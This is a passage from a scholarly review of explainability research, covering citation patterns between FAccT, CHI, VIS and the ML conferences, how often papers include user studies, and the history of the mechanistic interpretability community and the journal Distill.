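As before, m is the total number of links and L_c is the number inside cluster c. The new terms are in_c, the number of citations that papers in the cluster receive, and out_c, the number they make. Suppose a cluster of recent papers makes 60 of the network's 100 citations and receives 20. By chance, 0.6 × 0.2 = 12% of all citations would fall inside it. The ordinary formula ignores direction and gives 16%, so it understates how far the cluster's internal links exceed chance. The difference matters for a young conference, where many papers cite classics that are too old to cite them back.

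Two of the largest clusters were similar in size, one about fairness and machine learning and the other about explainability. The most cited paper in the explainability cluster was the one by Ribeiro and colleagues that introduced LIME, so explainability research around FAccT centred on a feature attribution method from machine learning.

The similar sizes are surprising, because FAccT published far more papers on fairness than on transparency. The likely reason is that the network also includes outside papers that cite FAccT papers or are cited by them, so a few dozen FAccT papers on explainability could bring in a large outside literature. This suggests that FAccT's explainability authors are connected to a large body of work elsewhere, though Laufer and colleagues do not report which venues published it.

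The explainability cluster had weaker links to the other clusters than the fairness cluster did. The two were about equally large, so size can't explain the difference, but subject matter might. Several of the ten largest clusters were about bias in areas such as image recognition, word embeddings (numerical representations of words) and online search. Researchers on those subjects have an obvious reason to cite work on fairness, and less reason to cite a method for scoring a model's inputs. Weak links between clusters on different subjects are not what Cunningham and Greene mean by a knowledge gap.

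None of the ten largest clusters has a name referring to HCI or visualization. But Laufer and colleagues named the clusters after common words in paper titles, which reflect a paper's subject more than its methods. A separate analysis of the papers' full text found a topic for user studies, with typical words such as "participants", "human" and "decision", so HCI methods were present at FAccT.

Every paper in the network cites a FAccT paper or is cited by one, so explainability researchers with no citation links to FAccT do not appear. The published network also omits the 2021 conference, because the database behind it was last updated in 2020. A second database, which included 2021 but had more gaps in its citation links, produced very similar clusters.

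### What FAccT members reported

Laufer and colleagues also ran a survey, because citations don't show whether people at an interdisciplinary conference learn from each other. They emailed 918 authors, reviewers and organisers and received 60 replies. Respondents gave an average score of 3.95 out of 5 when asked how far FAccT had exposed its members to ideas from other disciplines, and 3.11 when asked how reviewers' varied backgrounds had affected the quality of peer review.

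The second average is close to the middle of the scale, but respondents must have disagreed sharply about mixed reviewing. The reported standard error was 0.229 for 55 answers. If Laufer and colleagues calculated it in the usual way, the standard deviation was 0.229 × √55, or about 1.7. The maximum on a five-point scale is about 2, which requires half of the respondents to choose 1 and the other half to choose 5.

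Their written comments support this. Several wanted a separate group of reviewers for each kind of expertise, but one objected that people would then review only their own discipline. Others described a divide between technical researchers, social scientists and activists. There was also a worry that FAccT might isolate people who care about values from the main technical community. If so, FAccT, which was founded to bring disciplines together, could move its own researchers further from the ML venues.

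The survey's 6.5% response rate is too low to establish how common any of these views were. People with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer, and the mailing list left out authors whose papers FAccT had rejected, who might have judged its reviewing more harshly. The questions were about the whole conference, not explainability. Exposure to other fields is also weak evidence that they influence research, because someone can enjoy a talk on law every year without using it in a paper.

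The programme chairs of FAccT (2025) wrote in a post about the review process that making it cohesive and inclusive across disciplines remained a challenge. No study appears to have extended the citation record of either FAccT or VIS beyond 2021.

### CHI and the ML venues

*Keeping Score* (2025) reports that CHI publishes surprisingly little research about its own field. *The Evolution of IJHCS and CHI* (2019) compared CHI with the HCI journal IJHCS. It found that CHI authors mainly cite CHI and two related conferences, UIST and CSCW, and that IJHCS authors also cite psychology journals.

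Chen's study of citations to HCI papers does not identify the fields that the outside citations come from. Among the CHI papers cited in 2020, those from 2010, 2011 and 2015 had the highest ratios of outside to inside citations, and those from 2017 to 2019 had the lowest, possibly because outsiders take longer to discover a paper. If so, any new line of HCI research, including work on explanations, will look isolated at first.

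*Past, Present, and Future of Citation Practices in HCI* (Oppenlaender, 2024) is the most detailed record of what CHI authors cite, covering 11,542 papers. The average CHI paper had 28.8 references in 2015 and 88.6 in 2024, an increase Oppenlaender traces to a 2016 rule change that excluded references from the page limit. Raw counts across those years are therefore misleading, because citations to FAccT or NeurIPS per CHI paper would have tripled even if their share of references had stayed the same.

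References to preprints on arXiv, where machine learning researchers usually post their papers, rose much faster, from 0.03 per CHI paper in 2015 to 4.24 in 2024, or from about 0.1% to 4.8% of all references. This is only weak evidence of more contact with machine learning, because HCI researchers post preprints too, and the count excludes machine learning papers cited in their conference versions.

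For the ML venues, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, compared 106,622 papers from 13 AI conferences, including 23,135 from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. They report that all five subfields they studied came to rely more on outside disciplines between 2000 and 2024. Their measure is the entropy of the subjects linked to a paper by citation:

H = −Σ p_k log p_k

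Here p_k is the share that belongs to subject k. H is zero when everything belongs to one subject, and it rises with the number of subjects and the evenness of their shares. A paper that divides its references equally between machine learning and physics gets the same score, 0.69, as one that divides them equally between machine learning and psychology. Entropy could therefore rise if ML authors read more physics and biology but no more HCI.

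Li and colleagues also compare the citations from subfield i to subfield j with an expected number:

E_ij = (N_i/N) × (N_j/N) × C

N_i and N_j are the numbers of papers in the two subfields, N is the total number of papers and C is the total number of citations. The formula assumes that all papers have equally long reference lists, which would distort a comparison of CHI with NeurIPS. Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026), in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, found an average of 55.2 references per NeurIPS paper in 2024, compared with 88.6 for CHI. If authors at both conferences gave VIS the same share of their references, CHI's interest in VIS would appear 1.6 times as strong as NeurIPS's.

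### Requirements for a decisive count

A better test would select explainability papers at every venue by the same rule. Keywords would miss too many, so people or a language model would have to read the abstracts. Moshkovitz and colleagues have already used a language model this way for the ML venues. The test would also have to count blog posts and forum articles as a separate category.

The reference lists should come from the papers themselves, because Semantic Scholar returned no references for about a third of the 32,559 papers that Muntakim and colleagues studied. Textual similarity is a poor substitute for citation data. In the same study, real citations crossed field boundaries 35% to 100% more often than links based on similar abstracts did. Preprints and published versions of a paper also need to be merged, since OpenAlex sometimes counts them separately.

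The expected number of citations from venue i to venue j should then depend on how many references the authors actually made:

E_ij = R_i × A_j/A_other

R_i is the number of references that explainability papers at venue i make to explainability papers at the other venues. A_j is the number of explainability papers already available from venue j, and A_other is the number available from all venues except i. If CHI papers made 1,000 of these references and VIS had published 5% of the papers available from venues other than CHI, the expected number of citations to VIS by chance would be 50.

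Leaving out each venue's citations to itself keeps a high self-citation rate from being mistaken for a low opinion of other venues. In the figures from Muntakim and colleagues, NLP papers made up 41% of the collection and cited each other about twice as often as expected, so about 82% of their citations stayed within NLP. The vision papers and NeurIPS received only the remaining 18%, so their average was necessarily far below the expected rate, whatever NLP authors thought of them. The share of references that leave a venue should therefore be measured separately from where those references go.

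Even a perfect count would give an uncertain ratio because the numbers are small. FAccT had fewer than 60 explainability papers in four years, so the number of citations from them to VIS expected by chance might be only ten. If there were actually five, the ratio of observed to expected citations would be 0.5, but random variation would make any true ratio from about 0.2 to 1.2 plausible. A more precise estimate would require combining several years of papers, which would hide recent changes.

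The result would also have to be compared with other subjects. If CHI and NeurIPS papers on recommender systems cite each other as rarely as their papers on explainability do, the cause lies in the conferences and not in explainability research. Finally, someone would have to read a sample of the citing sentences, because the table counts every citation equally. A machine learning paper may cite a CHI study in a list of ten works that call explanations important, or it may change its method because that study found that people misread feature scores.

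## What explainability papers offer as evidence

Learning what researchers accept as evidence requires reading their papers and recording what each one contains, such as a new method, a definition, a test of faithfulness or a user study. Citation counts show only whose work researchers mention. Published figures for the share of explainability papers with a user study include 22%, 11% and 0.7%. These figures differ largely because researchers chose and searched the papers in different ways, and the 0.7% figure is not a usable estimate.

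### Early counts

*What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?* (Doran, Schulz and Besold, 2017) is an early comparison of research fields based only on the words in their papers. The researchers searched conference proceedings from 2007 to 2016 for terms containing "explain", "interpret" or "compreh", covering NLP (ACL), machine learning (NeurIPS), computer vision (ICCV and ECCV) and cognitive science.

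Such terms were much more common in cognitive science than in the other three fields. This is weak evidence of interest in AI models, because cognitive scientists mostly use these words when trying to explain the mind. The neighbouring words are more informative. In cognitive science they included "participant", "task" and "effect", the vocabulary of experiments on people. ACL authors wrote about features, examples and words, and NeurIPS authors about methods, algorithms and results. Abdul and colleagues saw a similar split between testing on people and testing on datasets. Doran and colleagues included no HCI or visualization papers.

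They also distinguished two kinds of system. In an "interpretable" system, a user can study how the mathematics turns inputs into outputs. A "comprehensible" system accompanies its decision with words or pictures that the user has to interpret. Different users may then explain the same decision differently, which is a good reason to test such a system on people, but a word search can't show whether anyone ran such a test.

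In *Explainable AI*, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) suspected that AI researchers were designing explanations for themselves and not for the intended users. They read the 23 works on a reading list posted on the website of a 2017 workshop on explainable AI. The organisers had asked for suggestions, but Miller and colleagues had made none, so they could not have picked papers to suit their argument.

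One review of 23 explainability papers excluded a survey of psychological research and five papers judged off topic. Of the remaining 17, three were reviews or position papers with nothing to test. Of the other 14, four used data from human behaviour in their evaluation, including a paper on LIME. Eleven of the 17 cited no research on how people explain things to each other.

Four out of 14 is 29%, which is higher than most later figures. But Miller and colleagues called their survey "merely illustrative", and even if the reading list had been a random sample, a result from so few papers would be compatible with any true share from about 8% to 58%.

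### Tests in AI conference papers

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) examines 312 papers that introduced a method for explaining a model, found by searching the titles of papers from 12 conferences on AI, data mining and information retrieval between 2014 and 2020. A third of them offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked reasonable. Some quality of the explanations was measured in 58%, and 22% included a user study. Purely anecdotal papers became less common over the years, while the share with user studies stayed at around 20%.

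Nauta and colleagues sorted the evaluations with a widely used scheme of three levels. For a loan model, loan officers would use the explanations on real applications at the most demanding level. At the middle level, ordinary people would do a simplified version of the task. The lowest level involves no people, only calculations such as how much the model's output changes when a supposedly important detail is removed from the application. Only 23% of the user studies recruited experts in the relevant field, or about 16 papers, 5% of the total.

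A numerical score is not always better evidence than an example. Of the papers that measured something, about 40% measured a single property, often "coherence", which is how well an explanation agrees with what people already believe. Suppose a lender's model relies mainly on postcodes, but a loan officer expects income to matter most. The officer would give an explanation that wrongly puts income first a higher coherence score than a faithful one that puts the postcode first.

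More recent figures come from the 617 papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues classified. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model from Google, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed to do. The papers date from 2023 to 2025. As a check, they put the same questions to smaller samples from CVPR, a computer vision conference, and ACL:

| What the papers claim | ML venues | CVPR 2025 | ACL 2025 |
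|---|---|---|---|
| A new method as the main contribution | 77% | 77% | 66% |
| A formal definition of explainability | 11% | 0% | 4% |
| A test of faithfulness | 56% | 62% | 55% |
| A user study | 11% | 19% | 20% |
| Concept-based explanations as the main topic | 31% | 42% | 25% |
| Mechanistic interpretability as the main topic | 19% | 8% | 27% |
| Feature attribution as the main topic | 18% | 23% | 9% |

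Concept-based explanations describe a model through concepts that people can name, and this category includes sparse autoencoders. Papers can belong to more than one topic.

Moshkovitz and colleagues' main objection is that the field has produced methods before deciding what the methods should achieve. They consider the reply that deep learning also advanced through trial and error, long before anyone had a theory of it, and answer that deep learning had a clear measure of progress in the accuracy of its predictions. Explainability research has no such measure, so more trial and error may only add to the confusion.

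The reliability of these percentages depends on the language model's accuracy. Moshkovitz and colleagues answered 25 randomly chosen questions themselves and agreed with the model on 22 (88%). This is weak support for the rarer findings. If the model answered every question wrongly 12% of the time, it would report user studies in 12% of the papers even if none had one. It reported them in 11%, so its error rate on that question must be lower, but 25 answers spread over 20 questions are too few to show how much lower. The share was similar at all six conferences, from 8.6% to 11.4%. This is reassuring, but the model could also produce similar shares by making the same mistake at every conference, such as overlooking studies in appendices.

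User studies were almost twice as common at CVPR and ACL as at the ML venues, although Moshkovitz and colleagues describe the trends as similar. They give the sample sizes as 79 papers for CVPR and 108 for ACL, but the published percentages fit about 26 and 56, which would mean five user studies at CVPR and eleven at ACL. These samples are small enough that either rate alone could differ from the ML venues' 11% by chance, but together the two rates suggest a real difference.

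This helps to explain why Nauta and colleagues found user studies in 22% of papers, twice the share that Moshkovitz and colleagues found. The gap isn't good evidence that user studies have become rarer, because Nauta and colleagues included vision and language conferences, where the newer rates are still around 20%. They also counted only papers that introduced a method, but that can't account for the whole gap. Even if every user study at the ML venues came from such a paper, the share among those papers would be 14%. The choice of conferences probably explains much of the rest.

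### The figure of 0.7%

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) tried to cover the whole literature in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. With a librarian's help, they searched titles and abstracts in Scopus for "XAI", or for a word such as "explainable", "interpretable" or "transparent" next to "AI" or "machine learning". The search returned 18,254 papers and preprints. They then kept only those whose title or abstract also had "human", "user" or "end-user" just before a word such as "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview".

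Only 253 papers passed this filter. Suh and colleagues read them and removed 16 as off topic. Of the remaining 237, 128 had tested an explanation with people and 109 had not. Those 128 papers are 0.7% of the 18,254.

The researchers did not read the other 18,001 papers, and the calculation treats all of them as having no human study. The filter does not include "user study" or "participants", so it would reject an abstract that says "we ran a user study with 200 participants". It would also miss a study described only in the body of a paper. Such cases are probably common. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviewed 52 publications with user studies of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a model. In about half of them, the user study was an addition to a paper about a new technique.

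The effect on the estimate is easy to calculate. If u is the share of the unread papers that contain a human study, the true rate r is:

r = (128 + 18,001u) / 18,254

If u is zero, r is 0.7%; if u is 10%, r is 10.6%; and if u is 20%, r is 20.4%. So r depends almost entirely on u, which Suh and colleagues did not measure. Reading a random sample of 200 rejected papers would have given a far better estimate.

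Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold error would raise the rate only to 7%. But their method doesn't limit the error to a factor of ten. If the true rate were the 22% that Nauta and colleagues found, the error would be a factor of about 31.

Other searches confirm that the filter missed many papers. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) counted 220 papers with user studies of explainable AI between January 2012 and July 2022, including 84 from 2021 alone. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) covers about 82 such papers in that field alone. The percentages from Nauta and colleagues and from Moshkovitz and colleagues imply nearly 70 papers with user studies in one sample and about 65 in the other. The samples cover different years and only a handful of conferences, yet together they contain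 more than 128 such papers. Some of these papers would not be among the 18,254, because an abstract about "interpretable neural networks" doesn't match the original search.

The 0.7% figure is therefore a minimum. Suh and colleagues' result for the papers they did read is more reliable. Of the 237 that were on topic and used words suggesting human involvement, 46% had not tested their explanations with people. Some of these had compared an explanation with labels people had supplied earlier, and others argued that a method explainable by design needed no test.

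The 128 human studies also varied in quality. Thirteen did not report the number of participants, and several had only two or three experts. Many asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable, or had them compare it with an alternative that was obviously worse.

Suh and colleagues also misreport the earlier survey by Miller and colleagues. They write that none of the 23 works on the reading list included empirical testing, but Miller and colleagues had recorded human data in four of the on-topic papers.

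### Rates in HCI and visualization

HCI researchers surely run more user studies than machine learning researchers do, but figures on how often each group runs them are hard to find. Moshkovitz and colleagues say that user studies are more common at HCI venues and cite a survey by Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021), *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*. *Explain To Decide* (2023) notes that the survey included only papers that ran an experiment with people and left out purely qualitative studies. Because every paper in the survey has a user study, it can't show how common such studies are.

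Newer reviews have the same limitation. *Explanation User Interfaces* (Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, 2025) reduced 7,084 search results to 146 papers, but one condition for inclusion was a user study. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) selected 100 articles and excluded those that had only simulations. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* gathered 97 papers from nine conferences, including CHI, FAccT and the ML venues, and again kept only those with human subjects. These reviews show that there is a substantial literature of user studies, but not what proportion of explainability papers include one, because they don't count the papers without them.

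The closest figure for how often HCI papers on explainability evaluate a system with people comes from a review with another purpose. In *How Human-Centered Explainable AI Interface Are Designed and Evaluated*, Nguyen, Canossa and Zhu (2024) searched the ACM's digital library for papers with "explainable AI" or a similar term in the abstract and "user" or "participant" anywhere in the text. They found 96 papers, and 53 met the inclusion criteria, which required at least one user study with reported results. About 45 of the 53, or about 47% of the original 96, involved people in evaluating a system. The rest of the 53 involved people only at earlier stages, for example to find out what users needed.

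Nguyen and colleagues did not offer this as a rate, and it has errors in both directions. Requiring the word "user" or "participant" favours papers with user studies, but they kept only one paper when several described the same study. The ACM's library also covers more than CHI, including FAccT and data mining conferences. Still, 47% is so far above 11% that these problems probably don't explain the whole difference.

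| Source | Papers counted | How the counters found user studies | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | 14 research papers from a workshop's reading list | Reading | 29% |
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 papers with a new method, from 12 conferences, 2014–2020 | Reading | 22% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, 2023–2025 | Language model | 11% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 papers and preprints in Scopus | Keywords, then reading | At least 0.7% |
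| Nguyen and colleagues | 96 papers in the ACM's library that mention users or participants | Reading | About 47% |

None of these sources gives a separate rate for VIS or FAccT. A single rate for VIS could mislead, because "user study" covers very different kinds of evidence. For example, Cheng and colleagues interviewed three medical students about their visualization system. Those interviews meet the rule that Nguyen and colleagues used, but Lai and colleagues would have excluded them as qualitative.

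HCI studies vary in the same way. The 100 articles that Zhang and colleagues reviewed contain 121 user studies, with between 3 and 680 participants. Of these, 65 were quantitative, 20 were qualitative and 36 used both approaches. A handful of interviews can reveal why a loan officer ignores an explanation, but not whether explanations reduce mistaken rejections. An experiment with hundreds of online volunteers might measure that effect in a simplified task and still miss what happens in a bank. Communities with the same rate of user studies could therefore offer quite different evidence.

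### How practitioners check explanations

The methods in recent ML papers also differ from those people use. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 43 researchers and practitioners about a recent project and based their main results on 34, excluding nine who used only models simple enough to understand directly. Of the 34, 71% had used feature attribution, 29% concept-based explanations and 12%, or four people, mechanistic interpretability. At the ML venues, mechanistic interpretability was a slightly more common topic than feature attribution.

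HCI researchers also concentrate on established methods. Among the explanation interfaces that Cappuccio and colleagues reviewed, importance scores for input features, Shapley values and counterfactuals each appeared about 30 times. Techniques based on neuron activity appeared seven times. Timing may be part of the reason, since the review goes back to 2013 and its search ended in 2024. But the imbalance means that existing user studies of interfaces provide little evidence about the methods that much of the work at ML venues now focuses on.

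Just over half of the survey respondents cited ease of use or good documentation as a reason for choosing a method, and 47% cited popularity. Only 29% cited rigorous research. The 24 respondents who used feature attribution named 16 different techniques.

When asked how they had checked that the explanations were correct, 44% of respondents said they had compared them with expert knowledge, 38% had run simple sanity checks and 35% had used a numerical measure. Only 12% had run a user study. Almost a quarter had not evaluated correctness, and most of these assumed the explanations were right because they matched expectations. Comparing explanations with expert knowledge has the same weakness as the coherence scores, because an explanation can do well by hiding a model's strange behaviour.

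Of the 34 survey respondents, 76% said that explanations had helped them moderately or significantly, but 44% reported not knowing how to check an explanation's quality, and 44% reported trouble making the results clear to end users. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that satisfied users may have been more willing to respond, and that practitioners can be enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstand. The small sample makes each percentage very uncertain. Because 71% of respondents worked in academia, the results are more representative of researchers who apply these methods than of banks or hospitals.

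### Research that is not meant for end users

People who study the internals of models can reply that they want to discover, for example, how a network does arithmetic, not to help loan applicants or bank staff. They need to know whether the proposed mechanism is the real one, and asking people whether they like the explanation won't tell them that.

Nauta and colleagues collected several arguments for leaving people out of tests of faithfulness. People favour simple explanations that match their expectations, so they could give lower ratings to a method that describes the model more accurately. Visual inspection can also mislead, because some saliency maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in an image without using the model. Someone who sees the outline of a bird may take it as the model's reason for answering "bird".

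These arguments are strong against studies that ask people whether an explanation looks right, but weaker against studies that measure performance on a task, such as finding a fault in the model. Moshkovitz and colleagues therefore recommend task-based studies.

They also accept part of the reply. They aim their criticism mainly at methods that claim to be useful to particular people, and they exempt research on model internals whose main goal is scientific understanding. Suh and colleagues concede that work on mechanisms may not need human tests, though they believe such cases are a small minority. Miller and colleagues never asked for human experiments in every paper, and considered other tests valid for methods at an early stage.

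The exempt group may not be so small at the ML venues. The share of papers on mechanistic interpretability rose between the two years sampled at each conference, from 18% to 23% at NeurIPS, 8% to 17% at ICML and 20% to 30% at ICLR.

However, exempting these papers would not change the overall picture much. If none of the papers on mechanistic interpretability had a user study, the rate among the remaining papers at the ML venues would be 13% instead of 11%. It would rise to 21% if the papers on concept-based explanations were also removed, assuming that none of those had a user study and that no paper covered both topics. Even on these generous assumptions, about four in five of the remaining papers had no user study. There is also reason to doubt that research on internals explains the low rate, because ACL had both a larger share of papers on mechanistic interpretability and more user studies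 than the ML venues.

Research on model internals still needs evidence that its explanations are faithful. Only 56% of all papers from the ML venues claimed to have tested faithfulness, and Moshkovitz and colleagues do not report a separate figure for mechanistic interpretability.

The exemption also doesn't cover claims about people. Moshkovitz and colleagues criticise papers that extract "human-understandable concepts" without defining what a concept is. A researcher who labels a sparse autoencoder feature "missed payments", for example, may be claiming both that the feature affects the model's decisions and that readers can tell from the label what the feature responds to. Researchers can test the first claim by changing the feature's strength inside the model. One way to test the second is to give people the label and ask them to predict which loan applications will activate the feature.

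Alignment-motivated interpretability falls partly under the exemption, since much of it investigates how networks work. But it is often intended for oversight, and Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that explanations with that purpose should be tied to the judgments they are meant to support. By that standard, researchers can establish a mechanism without a user study, but to claim that knowing the mechanism helps a safety team, they would have to show that the team catches dangerous models more often when it has that knowledge.

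## How alignment-motivated interpretability became a separate community

Alignment-motivated interpretability developed largely outside academic conferences. Its researchers called their work "mechanistic interpretability" and, until mid-2023, published mostly on blogs and internet forums. Saphra and Wiegreffe traced how this community became separate, using papers, forum posts and social media messages. Both are NLP researchers, so their history comes from one side of the divide, though they discussed it with Chris Olah and Neel Nanda, two leading figures on the other side.

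### Origins in vision and language

By 2016, NLP researchers were publishing detailed analyses of what neural networks had learned about grammar, but many of these researchers struggled to find an audience. That changed with the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which appeared in 2017 and soon led the rankings on standard language tasks. The first BlackboxNLP workshop, in 2018, immediately became one of the most popular workshops at any ACL conference, and the main conference added an interpretability track in 2020.

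Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly that same year, in computer vision. Interpretability there mostly meant saliency maps, whose reliability researchers increasingly doubted. Olah wanted a name for a different approach, the study of "circuits", groups of connected components that together carry out a task inside a network. Researchers at OpenAI published the first series of articles on circuits between March 2020 and April 2021. Some of them then moved to Anthropic, another AI company, and began to study language models in the same way.

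The approach was new in vision, but Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that in language it continued what NLP researchers were already doing. The newcomers still made discoveries, including the induction head, which helps a model continue a repeated pattern. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that bring in information from earlier in the text. When the text so far is "ABABA", some heads locate an earlier "A" and others attend to whatever came after it, so the model can predict "B". NLP researchers had already described single heads that behave predictably. The new work, which explained how pairs of heads interact, excited them too.

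Unfamiliarity with NLP was common throughout machine learning at the time. Saphra's earlier analysis of the 2020 ICML conference found that more than three times as many papers cited the computer vision conference CVPR as cited any ACL conference. The NeurIPS figures from Muntakim and colleagues suggest that machine learning researchers continued to neglect NLP work. Researchers who came to language models through machine learning could therefore easily miss the ACL literature, whether or not they cared about alignment.

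### The parallel community

Many of the new researchers came from outside machine learning. They had heard the argument that language models might threaten humanity's survival and that understanding the models could reduce the danger. They shared findings on the chat services Discord and Slack, at invitation-only workshops, and on two linked discussion sites, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. In popular guides for beginners, the reading lists on language models often began with work from 2021 or 2022, so they left out the first five years of NLP research on interpreting these models.

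The two communities had little contact. Many NLP researchers did not know that the new community existed, and Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that its members may have interpreted the NLP researchers' absence from the forums as a lack of interest.

The groups clashed once the newcomers began to publish at conferences. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, complained in 2023 that one paper failed to engage with "a large body of work" from the previous five years. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote similar complaints from five other researchers. These six complaints show that some researchers were irritated, but not how many papers had ignored earlier work.

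By then the word "mechanistic" had four meanings:

| Meaning | Research it covers |
|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Work that finds the causal mechanisms inside a model that lead from input to output |
| Broad technical | Any work that describes a model's internals |
| Narrow cultural | Any work by members of the mechanistic interpretability community |
| Broad cultural | Any interpretability research, especially on language models |

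If an NLP researcher trains a probe and finds information about race in the middle layers of a loan model, the work is mechanistic in the broad technical sense but not in the narrow technical sense, because a probe reveals only a correlation. In the narrow cultural sense, the same experiment would be mechanistic if someone from the alignment community had done it. A bar chart of feature attribution scores would be mechanistic only in the broadest sense.

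The narrow cultural meaning of "mechanistic interpretability" describes authors instead of methods, which led to odd classifications. In a 2022 guide to the field, Nanda wrote that mechanistic interpretability "feels distinct" because of its culture and research taste. Nanda classed activation patching as mechanistic and credited it to a 2022 paper on editing facts in language models, but did not class the paper itself as mechanistic, even though it relies on patching. Other researchers had already used the technique in 2020.

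Saphra and Wiegreffe also classify papers by their lead authors' social ties. They assign a paper to the mechanistic community if its lead authors entered the field through that community or through alignment, and to NLP interpretability if they have close ties to ACL. This makes the two groups socially separate by definition, so the claim that they did similar work and that one often failed to cite the other is more informative.

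### The journal Distill

The first articles on circuits appeared in Distill, a journal launched in March 2017 that brought interactive visualization into machine learning research. Nielsen (2017) wrote in Distill that the ideal article would be a single environment for explanation, code, data and interactive graphics, in which people could work directly with a model. The founders also wanted academic credit for work that doesn't fit into a PDF, an aim set out in Distill's *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*. Distill's contributors included visualization specialists such as Arvind Satyanarayan, who co-wrote a 2018 article on interfaces for interpretability.

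The editors paused the journal on 2 July 2021 and never resumed it. Distill (2021) explains why. They had expected the status of a journal to help unconventional work count towards academic careers. After four years they concluded that open-minded institutions took good articles seriously wherever they appeared, and that conservative ones were still not persuaded. They also decided that the main obstacle was the effort and the rare mix of scientific and design skills that such articles require. In their advice to authors, they warned that an article often took more than 100 hours.

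The editors were unpaid volunteers who spent more than 50 hours on some early submissions, improving the diagrams and text. This made them mentors to authors whom they might then have to reject. They also wrote a noticeable share of the articles because few other people had the skills. Critics accused them of using the journal to promote their own work, so they held back several of their own articles. More than one editor burned out.

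The Distill editors' account suggests that combining the two fields takes a lot of work and that academic careers don't reward it reliably. This is their own assessment, and they offer no data on how universities treated Distill authors. None of the reasons they give suggests that machine learning researchers lacked interest in visualization, and Distill claimed tens of thousands of readers for its articles.

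Distill's editors advised future authors to publish articles like Distill's on their own websites or submit them to the VIS workshop on visualization for AI explainability. Olah was one of the four people who drafted this advice, and later in 2021 the circuits work continued on a website run by Anthropic's researchers. The site kept Distill's interactive diagrams, but it was no longer a neutral venue. The editors had pointed out that an article on one organisation's blog can seem to belong to that organisation, which may put off outside collaborators, and they had suggested giving each article its own website to avoid this.

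### How the way of publishing affects citation

Distill's editors wrote that peer review can, among other benefits, push research groups at different institutions to engage with each other's criticism. A reviewer who knows the NLP literature can ask an author to cite it. Authors who self-publish may get excellent comments from friends, but those friends have probably read the same work.

Anyone can read, write or answer a forum post without belonging to a university. But academic databases don't index forum posts, so outsiders rarely come across them. Academics do cite posts they know about. The logit lens, a way of reading off what a language model would predict if it stopped at an earlier layer, comes from a 2020 post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, which Saphra and Wiegreffe cite alongside academic papers on the same method.

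Private channels let people discuss half-formed ideas early, but they leave outsiders nothing to cite. Some members of the alignment community also favored secrecy because they feared that published findings would help companies build more dangerous AI. Others in the community wanted more contact with academics. If that fear is justified, a missing citation matters little by comparison, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from pointing out that a result is old or wrong.

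A new vocabulary makes even public work hard to find. The word "mechanistic" was useful in 2020 because it distinguished the study of circuits from saliency maps. It also gave newcomers a search term, but searching for "mechanistic interpretability" turns up little NLP work from before 2020, even when the methods are similar. Likewise, NLP researchers who search for "probing" may miss posts that describe a probe under another name.

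Publishing quickly on the web makes small results available that most laboratories would keep to themselves. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 included early experiments and minor points, some of which the team never expects to turn into a paper. The team asked readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. That is a fair warning about reliability, but people don't usually review the literature before making such remarks. If other researchers build on these notes, their papers can miss the same references.

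These explanations are all plausible, but nobody seems to have measured how much any of them reduces citation. One test would be to compare the reference lists of research that appeared first as a forum post and later as a conference paper. If peer review makes authors engage with other fields, NLP papers should make up a larger share of the later list.

### Criticism from inside the alignment community

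Some alignment researchers thought their community was too closed. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2023), a survey of methods for studying the internals of neural networks, has 21 subsections on different kinds of work. Only one is about circuits, and only four rely heavily on research from the alignment community. In 2023 one of the survey's authors used these figures to argue that the community had concentrated on too few topics. The figures are rough, because one subsection may cover far more research than another.

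According to this critic, most of the work came from a few places whose researchers knew each other personally. Experienced members often told newcomers to start a project and not spend much time reading. Some dismissively called everything outside their own approach "traditional interpretability". The critic expected researchers to repeat existing work under new names, and to have few alternatives if the small set of similar approaches they relied on failed. For example, the community had done little to design models that are easier to understand from the start, although other researchers had simple methods for this that can be combined with later analysis.

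Several alignment researchers agreed, and saw the same habits in their community's work on causality and on teaching AI systems human values. One argued that people are unlikely to improve on a field they don't know, since hundreds of others may already be working on the same question.

Others defended the community. One said that reinventing and reframing ideas can be valuable in itself. Another thought the charge of reinvention went too far. The critic had compared the study of circuits with program synthesis, the automatic writing of computer programs, because both require finding a program that fits observed behaviour. The second defender answered that two problems can be similar without one field having reinvented the other, and that studying toy problems has often led to useful theories in science. The critic accepted the point about science but replied that toy problems must eventually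 lead to competitive engineering, and that six years of research on circuits had shown no clear trend in that direction.

The defenders mostly disputed how much work the community had repeated and whether the repetition did harm, not whether a few groups dominated. Concentration can also be an advantage, because a small group with shared assumptions can pursue an idea that reviewers in an established field might reject. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the mechanistic community with making interpretability popular. But the community could have pursued the same ideas while also reading the NLP papers.

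### Convergence with NLP

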